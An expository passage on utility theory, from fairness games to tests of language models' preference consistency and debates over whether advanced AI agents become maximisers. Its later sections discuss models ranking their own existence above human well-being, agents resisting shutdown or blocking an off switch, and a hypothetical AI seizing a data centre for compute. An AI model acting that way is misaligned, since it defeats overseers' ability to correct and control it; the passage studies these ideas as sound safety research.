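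Portmore wanted, in part, to keep the attractive idea that it is never wrong to bring about the best available outcome, without giving up common-sense duties. Critics reply that the ranking of outcomes can't explain anything if the philosopher had to know what was right before writing it down. Portmore answers that the ranking can reflect the reasons each person has for preferring one outcome to another. Ruth, for example, may have more reason to care about her own promise because she made it, though she had that reason before anyone expressed it as a number.

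Campbell Brown proved in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the method cannot work for every moral theory. He defined consequentialism strictly, as a theory on which everybody should maximise the same good, and showed that such a theory must meet three conditions. It must give everyone the same aims. It must always leave at least one permitted option, which rules out true moral dilemmas. Its verdicts must also be consistent across different choices, a condition he calls dominance. For each condition, he described a moral theory that breaks it.

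Ruth's ranking breaks the first condition, since it gives special weight to her own promises. This matters to a philosopher who wants one standard of goodness for everyone, but not to an economist, who already gives each person a separate utility function. Dilemmas are harder to fit into a utility function. Some people think that a parent who can save only one of two children does wrong whichever she saves. A utility function can rank one option above the other or rank them equally, but either way at least one is at the top, and nothing in the function marks it as wrong. As for dominance, if a morality made the guest's table manners a duty, no single ranking of slices could produce its verdicts. As before, an economist could describe the slices more fully if he had an independent reason to.

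Absolute prohibitions cause a different problem once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a judge believes she must never convict an innocent person. If her utility function subtracts 1,000 for each such conviction and adds 1 for every life saved, she will convict an innocent man to save 1,001 lives. If it subtracts an infinite amount, she can never convict anybody, because there is always some chance that the defendant is innocent. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises a difficulty of this kind.

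The judge could instead convict whenever she is at least 99 per cent sure. But if she convicts 100 people in unrelated cases, each on evidence of exactly that strength, the chance that all of them are guilty is only about 37 per cent. Her rule permits every verdict, even though she has probably convicted at least one innocent person. This rule fits an ordinary utility function in which a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Courts that convict on strong but imperfect evidence may therefore be closer to the maximising model than the language of absolute rights suggests.

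### Putting numbers on envy and guilt

The ultimatum game lets economists estimate how much money people will give up over fairness. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple utility function for players who dislike inequality. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − α(y − x) when she has less, and U = x − β(x − y) when she has more.

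Here α measures how much she minds being behind (envy), and β measures how much she minds being ahead (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no greater than α.

A responder who receives an offer of s from £10 leaves the proposer with 10 − s. If s is below half, accepting gives her a utility of s − α(10 − 2s), and rejecting gives both players nothing, which has a utility of 0. She accepts if

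s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α).

With an envy weight of 1, the smallest offer she accepts is £10/3, or about £3.33. With no envy she accepts any offer, and however envious she is, she never requires more than £5.

Fehr and Schmidt suggested that about 30 per cent of people have an envy weight of 0, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. A proposer who cares only about money and knows these figures faces the following options:

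| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer's expected money |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 30% | £3.00 |
| £2.50 | 60% | £4.50 |
| £3.33 | 90% | £6.00 |
| £4.44 | 100% | £5.56 |

Even a selfish proposer should therefore offer about a third. A proposer whose guilt weight is above 0.5 offers half, because each pound she gives up narrows the gap between the players' payoffs by two pounds.

Fehr and Schmidt chose these weights partly to match ultimatum games, so matching those games is not much of a test of their function. The same function also explains why fairness can disappear under competition, which is more impressive. When several proposers compete for one responder, the responder often ends up with nearly everything. A proposer who dislikes this can't prevent it by making a low offer, because someone else will make a higher one. Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked later argued that Fehr and Schmidt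 had been too free in choosing weights to suit their data.

### Fifteen small-scale societies

The first ultimatum games mostly involved students. For *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Joseph Henrich and a team that included Gintis and Fehr organised games in 15 small-scale societies, among them foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia.

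The Machiguenga hardly ever rejected an offer, however small. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers sometimes offered more than half, and responders sometimes refused. The researchers explain that accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver and can lower the recipient's standing.

Offers were higher in societies where people gained more from working with others outside their family, as whale hunters do, and where they traded more in markets. These two features accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in average offers between societies, while individuals' age, sex and wealth explained little. The percentage is rough because it comes from only 15 societies, which the researchers ranked partly by their own judgement.

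Fehr and Schmidt's function can fit the low offers and their rejection if each society has its own envy weight, with the Machiguenga's near zero. But it does not explain why the weights differ. Comparing whale hunting with more solitary work starts to explain this, much as institutional economists would expect.

Refusals of generous offers are much harder to fit. A responder who accepts £6 from £10 is £2 ahead, so her utility is 6 − 2β, where β is her guilt weight. She would refuse only if β were greater than 3, and Fehr and Schmidt exclude anything above 1 because someone with a weight of 3 would burn her own money just to avoid having more than a stranger. A more natural explanation is that she is refusing to take on an obligation, which the amounts of money do not show.

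### The same money and different choices

A function of final payoffs predicts that people will treat the same payoffs in the same way, however they came about. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003). The proposer could always offer a split of 8 for himself and 2 for the responder, but the other split he could have offered varied. These were the rejection rates for the 8–2 offer:

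| The proposer could instead have offered | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
|---|---|
| 5 for himself, 5 for the responder | 44% |
| 2 for himself, 8 for the responder | 27% |
| Nothing different | 18% |
| 10 for himself, 0 for the responder | 9% |

On Fehr and Schmidt's formula, accepting the offer is worth 2 − 6α, so anyone whose envy weight α is above a third should reject it in every version. But many people judged the offer by its alternatives, much as the polite guest judges a slice of cake. Outcomes also mattered, since 18 per cent rejected the unequal split even when the proposer had no choice.

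In *Humanomics* (2019), Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson conclude from such results that economists should return to Adam Smith's account of moral sentiments, in which people judge conduct by whether it is proper in the circumstances. Adam Smith wrote that approval always includes "a sense of propriety quite distinct from the perception of utility". He also held that kindness deserves reward when it comes from a proper motive.

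Trust games provide some of their evidence. In an experiment that Vernon Smith published with Kevin McCabe and Mary Rigdon in 2003, the first player could end the game with 20 for each player or pass the decision to the second. The second player could choose 25 each, or 30 for herself and 15 for the first player. When the first player chose to pass, 65 per cent of second players chose the equal split. In another version, the first player had no choice and the second player made the only decision, and only 33 per cent chose the equal split.

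Fehr and Schmidt's function gives the equal split a utility of 25 and the unequal split 30 − 15β, so a second player with a guilt weight β above one third should take the equal split in both versions. Vernon Smith and Wilson explain the difference by gratitude. The second player has reason to be grateful to a first player who chose to give up a certain 20 so that both might do better, but not to one who had no choice. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 17 second players faced the first version and 27 the second.

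Vernon Smith and Wilson tested a related idea in *Equilibrium Play in Voluntary Ultimatum Games* (2018). Adam Smith thought nobody could extort kindness by force, yet in an ordinary ultimatum game the responder can threaten to leave both players with nothing. Vernon Smith and Wilson let responders decide first whether to play. Players then made and accepted very unequal offers much more often than in the ordinary game. Consent may have made those offers seem acceptable, though the people who agreed to play may also have minded inequality less.

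Uri Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) provides another test, using lies. One player chose a message to send to a partner who did not know the payoffs. The honest message would probably lead to $5 for the sender and $15 for the partner, and the lie to the reverse. Fifty-two per cent of senders lied. When other people chose directly between the same two outcomes, with about the same chance of getting the one they chose, 90 per cent chose the $15 for themselves. Many people would therefore take the money from a stranger but would not lie to get it. Their utility function would have to include the act as well as its result.

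Economists have written utility functions that depend on more than outcomes. Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) makes a player's utility depend partly on how kind she believes the other player is being, which she judges by comparing what he gives her with what he could have given her. This can explain why responders resent an 8–2 offer more when the proposer could have split the money equally, and why second players reward someone who chose to trust them. It does not explain reluctance to lie, which needs a separate term.

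Rabin's measure also treats a larger gift as kinder. An Au villager who refuses an offer of more than half the money would therefore seem to be rejecting kindness. To write a utility function for him, an economist would first have to learn what accepting a gift means in his village.

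## Language models tested for consistent preferences

Researchers have also given large language models the tests economists use to check whether preferences are consistent. Language models are convenient subjects because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and an experimenter can ask each question in a new session so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

In an early experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency score was above 0.997 in all four, while Dutch adults averaged 0.881 in a similar task. Its scores fell when the experimenters stated the prices differently.

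As with people, a model can score this well by following a simple rule. If it always spent half its budget on each good, it would score a perfect 1. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. The role a model is given may matter too, since Andrews cites Wen (2025), who found that models broke GARP much more often when told to act as, for example, an economist or a biotechnology expert.

### Five hundred states of the world

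Mazeika, Yin and colleagues claimed in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as the models get larger. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

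They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x and y have the same average utility, the model picks each half the time. If x is ahead by one unit and the square root is also one, the model picks x 84 per cent of the time.

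Larger models answered more decisively, and the utility function fitted their answers better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in a meaningful sense. They found some of these values alarming. In some cases, a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

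The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If the square root is one, three outcomes spaced one unit apart produce a cycle 4 per cent of the time, but three spaced two units apart produce one only 0.05 per cent of the time. Most triples drawn from 500 very different outcomes are probably easy to put in order. A model could therefore avoid cycles on this list and still be inconsistent when comparing outcomes that are closer together.

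Combining the two orders can make a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, because it would pick x in one order and y in the other. Models also could not answer that they preferred neither, as the woman with the Fabergé egg might. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that high-level findings from this study did not replicate under a different evaluation, and that small changes in method can greatly alter conclusions about a model's cultural values.

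### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested closer comparisons. If a model chooses A over B, it should normally also choose an improved version of A over B. They took statements from the list of 500 outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making ladders of seven. They kept 100 ladders after human reviewers and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the versions.

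They compared every version with 30 other statements, asking 20 times about each pair, ten times in each order. A model passes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. For example, if it chooses the seven versions 10, 20, 35, 50, 48, 75 and 90 per cent of the time, it fails because of the small dip at the fifth. Each model faced 3,000 of these tests. The GPT-5.4 family passed the following shares:

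| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped all three models, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle-sized model did best in both columns, so consistency did not simply increase with size.

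The test is strict, because a model fails if it dips at any of the six steps. If dips were independent, a model that dipped at one step in 20 would pass 74 per cent of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 Mini with reasoning. Nano's pass rate of 25 per cent would mean a dip at about one step in five. These dips are probably not just random noise, because Ajayi and colleagues used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, so repeating a question should usually produce the same answer. A dip suggests that the answer changed in at least one of the two orders.

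But the test is lenient in another way, because a model that always answered "A" would pass. Each version would win half the time, and a flat line passes. Ajayi and colleagues therefore also measured trends in the win rates.

Their results are compatible with the finding that larger models produce fewer cycles. Even GPT-5.4 Nano is much more capable than the weakest of the 23 earlier models, so consistency might rise with size at first and then level off. The ladders show that a utility function can fit a model's answers to one list well and still predict its answers poorly when someone makes an option slightly better.

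### Reading utilities from a model's scores

Economists have to infer a person's utilities from her choices, but Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tried to read a model's utilities directly. Before producing each word or part of a word, a language model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. At the standard setting, if the answers A and B have scores u_A and u_B, then

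P(A) / P(B) = e^(u_A − u_B).

In 1972 the economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula for people whose utilities have a fixed part and a random part. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat a model's scores as the fixed part of its utility.

The formula holds for any scores, even those of an untrained network. What needs testing is whether the scores from many separate questions fit one utility function. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and asked for a one-letter answer. They could read the scores of seven models that anyone can download. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they relied mostly on repeated answers. They marked the models from 0 to 1 on six tests:

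| Test | What a model must do to pass | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.857 (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters offered | 0.758 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.000 |
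| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a worse third one joins them | 0.122 (Gemma 4) | 0.920 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000 (Gemma 4 and others) | 0.836 (Llama 3.1 8B) |

The models were consistent about return and risk but not about features that should make no difference. Gemma 4's score for irrelevant alternatives corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15 when the third portfolio was added. Such a change need not affect the ranking, because a model whose odds of choosing A fell from 1,500 to one to 100 to one would still favour A. This test is therefore stricter than the axiom the polite guest broke, which concerns only which option is best.

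Favouring one letter matters when two portfolios are close, although Buchanan and Foster say it has no economic consequence when they are identical. They swapped the two portfolios and counted how often the seven downloadable models still picked the same position. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened with 14 per cent of the pairs that traded return against risk and 42 per cent of the pairs that had equal estimated utility. In the tests of transitivity, monotonicity and continuity, they removed this effect by averaging the two orders. Someone who asks a model once uses only one order, so the high scores on those tests may overstate how consistent the model is in use.

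They then estimated each model's attitude to risk with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. The second is better if β is below 0.0056. Leaving out any bias towards a position, the estimates imply that Alibaba's Qwen 3 (14B) would choose the second portfolio 86 per cent of the time, and Mistral's Ministral 3 only 33 per cent.

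These models seem to have different preferences, but the estimates also depend on wording. When Buchanan and Foster described the portfolios in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, at which it would choose the second portfolio 55 per cent of the time. The β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Rewording a question can therefore change the estimate as much as switching models, so it is hard to treat any one β as a model's own attitude to risk.

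Several of the 12 models are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and in the main experiment none could reason before answering. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning first, all four became more biased towards one position. This need not conflict with the gains from reasoning that Ajayi and colleagues found, because they combined answers from both orders of the options, which hides a consistent position bias.

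### Principles, choices and prices

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles models endorsed with their choices in particular scenarios. The study used 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and several scenarios for each question. One question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the scenarios for that question, a driverless car could save five pedestrians by hitting one other person, or by hitting two. The share of answers favouring a principle changed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from the first half of 2025.

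Some of these changes are not inconsistencies. Someone can accept one death to save five people but not two deaths. Another question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. In the scenario that followed, the model played Peter and had to say which of two women he liked. A model could answer that most people care more about looks and still pick the richer woman for Peter.

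*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clearer conflict. It repeats an old test in which subjects choose between two bets and also put a price on each. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview were given 28 pairs of gambles, in three prompt formats and at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings. In the post's example, a business has one sales lead with an 80 per cent chance of a $300 job and another with a 20 per cent chance of a $1,400 job. A model recommends calling the first lead but, in a separate session, puts a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern, known as preference reversal, in people in 1971. The post shows that it also occurs in models much newer than GPT-3.5.

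### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using GARP in training. A developer would give a model many budgets, calculate its efficiency score and penalise any score below 1. Nobody would have to decide which choices were right. The developer could also give the same problem in several wordings and penalise the model if rewording made its choices inconsistent. Andrews reports no experiment. A model could avoid the penalty by splitting every budget equally, and Andrews stresses that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible aims.

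Aguiar and Kashaev worry that such a penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, which is partly why they put GARP into the training data instead. But their model forecasts other people's purchases, so its better forecasts are not evidence that its own choices are consistent.

Buchanan and Foster changed a model's own choices by training Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a β of 0.0001 in one run and 0.0045 in another. On portfolios the model had not seen in training, they estimated β at 0.00009 and 0.0046 respectively. The longer run took about two and a half hours.

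A utility function can closely fit a model's scores even when the model does poorly on tests of consistency. An earlier version of this training mainly taught the model to match the target utilities. With the lower β, the utility function explained 99.97 per cent of the variation in the model's scores, but the model got only 0.61 for treating identical portfolios equally and 0.36 for ignoring irrelevant alternatives. Both marks rose above 0.94 after Buchanan and Foster added penalties for those faults.

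### Where a good fit comes from

A utility function might fit a model's answers because the model imitates human text, because its developers trained it to be consistent, or because it has a ranking that guides what it does.

Most writers agree that curing a disease is better than losing a wallet. A model that predicts what a typical writer would say will therefore rank many outcomes consistently, even if it has no aims. Imitation would also explain why models, like people, can choose one option but put a higher price on the other. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences?*, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between 12 tasks, and the two models' ratings had the same signs, though sometimes very different sizes. This gives the imitation explanation a little more support, because the models come from different companies but probably learnt from much of the same text. Copying people's choices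 cannot explain why GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people are, although a simple budgeting rule could.

Developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly, which may make those answers more consistent even if nobody intended it. The retrained Llama shows what deliberate training can do. Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their ladders to train more coherent models, but a model trained this way may pass the ladder test only because it was trained on similar ladders.

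A ranking that came from imitation or training could still guide action. People learn many of their preferences from others, and Claire keeps to the right no less reliably for having learned it from an instructor. Whether a model's answers predict its other behaviour therefore matters more than where they came from. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model towards the preferences of a citizens' assembly and found that its political bias fell, including in new scenarios. The training therefore changed more than a list of memorised answers, but this result does not show that the model would carry out a job differently.

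### From answers to conduct

Nair and Wang point out in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* that tests of models' values often use short answers, whereas people use models for long, open-ended ones. The difference may be even greater when a model works on a task for hours. An experimenter using a questionnaire lists two options and can average over both orders, but a model on a long task has to find the options itself, working under someone's instructions and with a growing record of what it has already done. For people, too, consistency in an experiment was almost unrelated to consistency in the supermarket.

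*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, comes closer to testing whether measured values predict behaviour. It uses 43,960 chat questions that each give a model a chance to express two values, such as self-preservation or respect for copyright. An automatic grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each value, and these scores are used to rank each model's values. The rankings sometimes, but not consistently, predicted what models did in other tests, which did not concern safety.

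A stronger test would use a long task in which the model had to notice for itself that its values were at stake. Suppose a model reliably ranks protecting rare animals above saving modest sums of money. An experimenter could ask it to choose a site for a warehouse, without mentioning wildlife, and include among hundreds of documents a survey that found rare bats at the cheapest site. If the ranking guides the model's work, it should raise the problem or choose another site, and the extra cost it accepts should roughly match its questionnaire answers. The experimenter should also vary the survey's position among the documents, in case the model takes account of the bats only when the survey comes first. The test would also have to include the leading models of October 2026, which are newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the newest models named in these studies.

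## Whether advanced AI agents should be modelled or built as maximisers

However inconsistent today's models are, some AI researchers expect more capable ones to become maximisers. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this prediction in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, made the argument more fully in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2017).

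### From exploitation to maximisation

Put together, their argument has four steps:

1. An agent whose choices break the axioms of expected utility theory will sometimes pay for nothing, like the professor in the money pump.
2. A capable agent would notice such losses and stop incurring them, or its developers would train it to stop.
3. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent that no longer breaks the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility.
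4. Money, computers and its own survival help a maximiser to get more of almost anything it might want, so it will try to secure them.

Omohundro thought that even a robot built only to play chess would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, unless its designers had taken care to prevent this. It would resist because it could not win games while it was off.

Inconsistent choices can cause losses even when nobody exploits them. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital spends £1 million on a treatment that saves one life but refuses to spend £200,000 on another that would also save one. If enough patients need the cheaper treatment, moving the £1 million would save five people instead of one. A hospital that made every such improvement would act as if it put a single price on a life, even if its managers hated the idea.

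### Two replies

In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued against the move from the third step to the fourth. His example is a robot that only twitches. If every possible history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0, then the robot maximises expected utility, and no trader can make it worse off by its own standard. A utility function can be constructed this way for any behaviour, just as dating each bundle of fruit made Omar a maximiser. So if utility can depend on whole histories, the third step is true of every agent, and we cannot use it to predict which agents will seek money or computers.

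The fourth step requires an agent that cares about results, such as games won or lives saved, and cares little about how it gets them. Developers may well build such agents, because customers pay for results. But then the reason to expect an agent that seeks many resources is that developers want agents that get results, and the theorem adds little to that reason.

Thornley's reply concerns the first step. An agent with gaps in its ranking, like the woman with the egg and the album, can avoid exploitation by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he tried to use such gaps. Suppose an agent runs a factory that makes 10 machines if someone turns the agent off at noon and 30 if it runs until evening. The agent could block the off switch by giving up one machine. An agent that maximised output would do so, because 29 machines are better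 than 10. Thornley's agent prefers more machines to fewer for any given stopping time, but has no preference between stopping at noon and stopping in the evening. If it blocks the switch, it makes 9 machines instead of 10 if it stops at noon, and 29 instead of 30 if it stops in the evening. Blocking the switch is worse either way, so the agent leaves it alone.

Nobody has shown that developers can reliably train this pattern into a powerful agent. But if it is possible, an agent can be capable and hard to exploit without being an expected-utility maximiser.

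Part of the original argument still holds. If an agent wants more of a resource and its training penalises wasting it, we should expect the agent to become more consistent in how it uses that resource. Competition similarly pushes firms towards profit, but not towards a particular style of office furniture. An agent trained to finish programming tasks quickly should stop wasting computing time, but that training doesn't push it to rank stopping at noon against stopping in the evening.

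An experimenter could test the stronger version by giving agents preferential gaps and then training them on ordinary work, without rewarding or punishing the gaps. If the gaps closed as the agents became more capable, Omohundro and Yudkowsky would be right that such agents become more like maximisers. If the agents kept the gaps and worked just as well, the argument would fail in the most important case. The results from the GPT-5.4 models are weak evidence at best, since the middle-sized model was more consistent than the largest.

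### Standards in place of preferences

Even if developers could build a perfect maximiser, they would have to decide what it should maximise. The usual answer is human preferences. Many companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward function to the replies and train their models to score well on it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify four assumptions behind this approach: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

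The first assumption is usually written as an equation called Boltzmann rationality. This is McFadden's formula again, in which the odds of choosing one option over another depend on the gap between their utilities, but with the gap multiplied by β. The number β measures how reliably a person picks the option she prefers. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect maximiser.

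But people with very different preferences can make the same choices. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time. He may like tea one unit more than coffee and have a β of 1, or he may like coffee one unit more than tea and have a β of −1, which means he tends to choose what he likes less. The equation gives the same probabilities in both cases. The second explanation is absurd only because we already know something about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simpler theories does not rule out such explanations.

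They also object that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. People also change their preferences, and may have no way of trading one value against another. Suppose Omar asks his AI assistant on Monday to block betting websites, and on Saturday night asks it to unblock them. An assistant that satisfies his preferences has to know which of the two to satisfy. It could try to work out what he would want if he made no errors, but that is preference purification again, and it has the same difficulties.

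Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers should instead align each system with standards that suit its social role. A narrow tool would follow the standards of its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant might remind Omar of what he said on Monday, ask what had changed and refuse to unblock the sites for him at midnight. Like the actor in Leibo and colleagues' theory, it would start from what its role calls for. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards, so there would be many systems with different standards rather than a single one maximising humanity's preferences.

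This handles Omar's case better, but it leaves much unresolved. Roles can have bad standards. In 1961, doctors who hid cancer diagnoses from their patients were doing what their profession expected, and a patient's preference to know was a reason to change that standard. Negotiation would help only if the people who lost out under the old standard had a real say. A developer may also end up training the model to maximise a reward function that measures how well it meets the standard, in which case the proposal changes what training maximises but doesn't remove maximisation.

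Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they cover a lot of ground briefly and do not claim a decisive argument for any one thesis. A developer could test the proposal by training two otherwise identical assistants, one on users' preferences between answers and the other on a standard agreed by users and other affected people. Users would bring both assistants problems that nobody had discussed beforehand, and some months later judge how each had handled them. If the users who had changed their minds in the meantime were no happier with the second assistant, the standard would have added nothing.

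### Institutions as well as machines

An assistant that meets a good standard may still work for a company that does not want it to. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the proposal to the institutions around AI systems. Its main example is a social media platform whose user wants meaningful connection. The platform records this as daily active use, advertisers see it as views of their adverts, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each level can succeed by its own measure while the user scrolls late into the night without finding that connection.

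They think preferences are partly to blame, because a preference ordering can reflect anything that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and pressure from others. It also leaves out the reasons behind the preferences. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another ranks them the other way round, an ordering makes this look like a difference in taste, even though each group could give arguments that the other might answer. Correcting for distorted preferences would not be enough, because somebody would first have to decide which ones were distorted.

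Many AI companies now write values in ordinary language instead, in documents called constitutions or specifications. Edelman and colleagues think this is too loose, because a text can mix real values with slogans and leaves the model to infer how they fit together. They want "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for, how it supports other values and how people might come to revise it. When a user asks for health advice, an assistant with such a model might find out that the user cares more about vitality and joy than about living as long as possible.

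In their own comparison of the three approaches, they describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Better information also would not fix a platform's incentives. Its managers may know that users regret their late nights and still earn more by keeping them awake. In that case the revenue target causes the harm, and a richer description of users' values might even help the platform exploit them. The project therefore depends heavily on its plans for markets and regulators, which have to give companies a reason to act on what they know.

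The part about representing values is easier to test than the part about institutions. Researchers could give a thick model and an ordinary preference model the same records and compare how well each predicts which of a user's choices she would still endorse a year later. If the thick model did no better, it would not be separating values from passing wants. To test the part about institutions, researchers would need platforms that adopted the new measures while under commercial pressure. If those platforms drifted back to maximising time on the site, the measures would not have been enough.

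### Doing mathematics mathematically

Both of these proposals change what an AI system should aim at, whereas Peli Grietzer's 2026 essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality*, suggests changing the form of the aim. Grietzer claims that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals, and that rational AI systems should not either. Rational people, on his account, act within practices, in a sense he takes from MacIntyre, and promote each thing they value in the manner of that thing, which he writes as "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly.

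Grietzer's main example is mathematics, as Terence Tao describes it. Tao lists many kinds of good mathematics, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear explanations. He observes that good work of one kind tends to lead to good work of the others, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that continues after it. Grietzer thinks it is artificial to split this, as an economist might, into a utility function over theorems and a theory about which theorems lead to others. When a mathematician judges that an idea is "on to something", that single judgement covers both how good the work is now and how much it will make possible.

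This works only if, among the things a mathematician can do as a mathematician, the best work is also roughly the best way to bring about more good mathematics. Grietzer calls this the material efficacy condition and admits that it has exceptions. For example, if a billionaire promised $100 billion for mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the long division would do more for mathematics than proving any theorem.

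Practices also protect their members from one another. A scientist who wanted only to maximise the spread of truth might use bribery or faked data to promote a theory she was sure of. If scientists promote their theories only by doing good science, their colleagues can catch those who are confident but mistaken.

Grietzer also gives a decision rule for values such as honesty and kindness. The agent adds two scores, one for how well the action itself displays the value and a smaller one for how much of the value its future actions are likely to display. Both scores have an upper limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3 for honesty:

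| Action | Honesty now (at most 10) | Honesty later (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a lie that secures a lifetime of honesty | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Tell the whole truth at once | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Tell nearly all of it and ask for help to do better | 9 | 3 | 12 |

This agent will never lie if it has a reasonably honest alternative, however much lying would increase its lifetime total of honest acts, so it is not maximising that total.

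The rule is a utility function, and Grietzer concedes in his notes that one can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility. On his definition, the agent differs from others because its utility depends heavily on whether it performs a particular action itself, even when the rest of history stays the same. His claim is therefore about the shape of the function and the reasoning behind it.

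### Would it take the data centre?

Omohundro's chess robot seizes resources because they help it win. Grietzer hopes that an AI mathematician would not take over the planet's computers, because doing so is not itself doing mathematics. He describes the prospects as "good, but not simple".

Applying the same kind of scoring to mathematics shows why. Suppose an AI mathematician can finish a modest proof with the computing time it has, scoring 6 for the proof's quality and 1 for what will follow from it. Or it can quietly take over a university's data centre for a night and prove something much better. If the takeover counts as a separate action, it scores 0 as mathematics and at most 3 for what follows, so the agent chooses the modest proof, which totals 7. But if the takeover counts as a step in writing the better proof, as picking up a pen would, the whole action might score 9 plus 2, and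 the agent would choose it over the modest proof.

So the answer depends on where one action ends and the next begins, and mathematics does not determine that. Grietzer raises this difficulty himself, asking whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI is doing it when it searches for new papers or "harvests Earth for compute".

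He answers first that practices need what he calls support practices, such as raising money or maintaining buildings, which have their own standards. But a support practice can go wrong in the same way. An AI marriage counsellor on Mars might be considerate to its one couple while stripping the Earth for computing power to counsel them better. He therefore adds virtues that apply to everything an agent does, so the counsellor would have to acquire its computers honestly, peacefully and with respect for other people.

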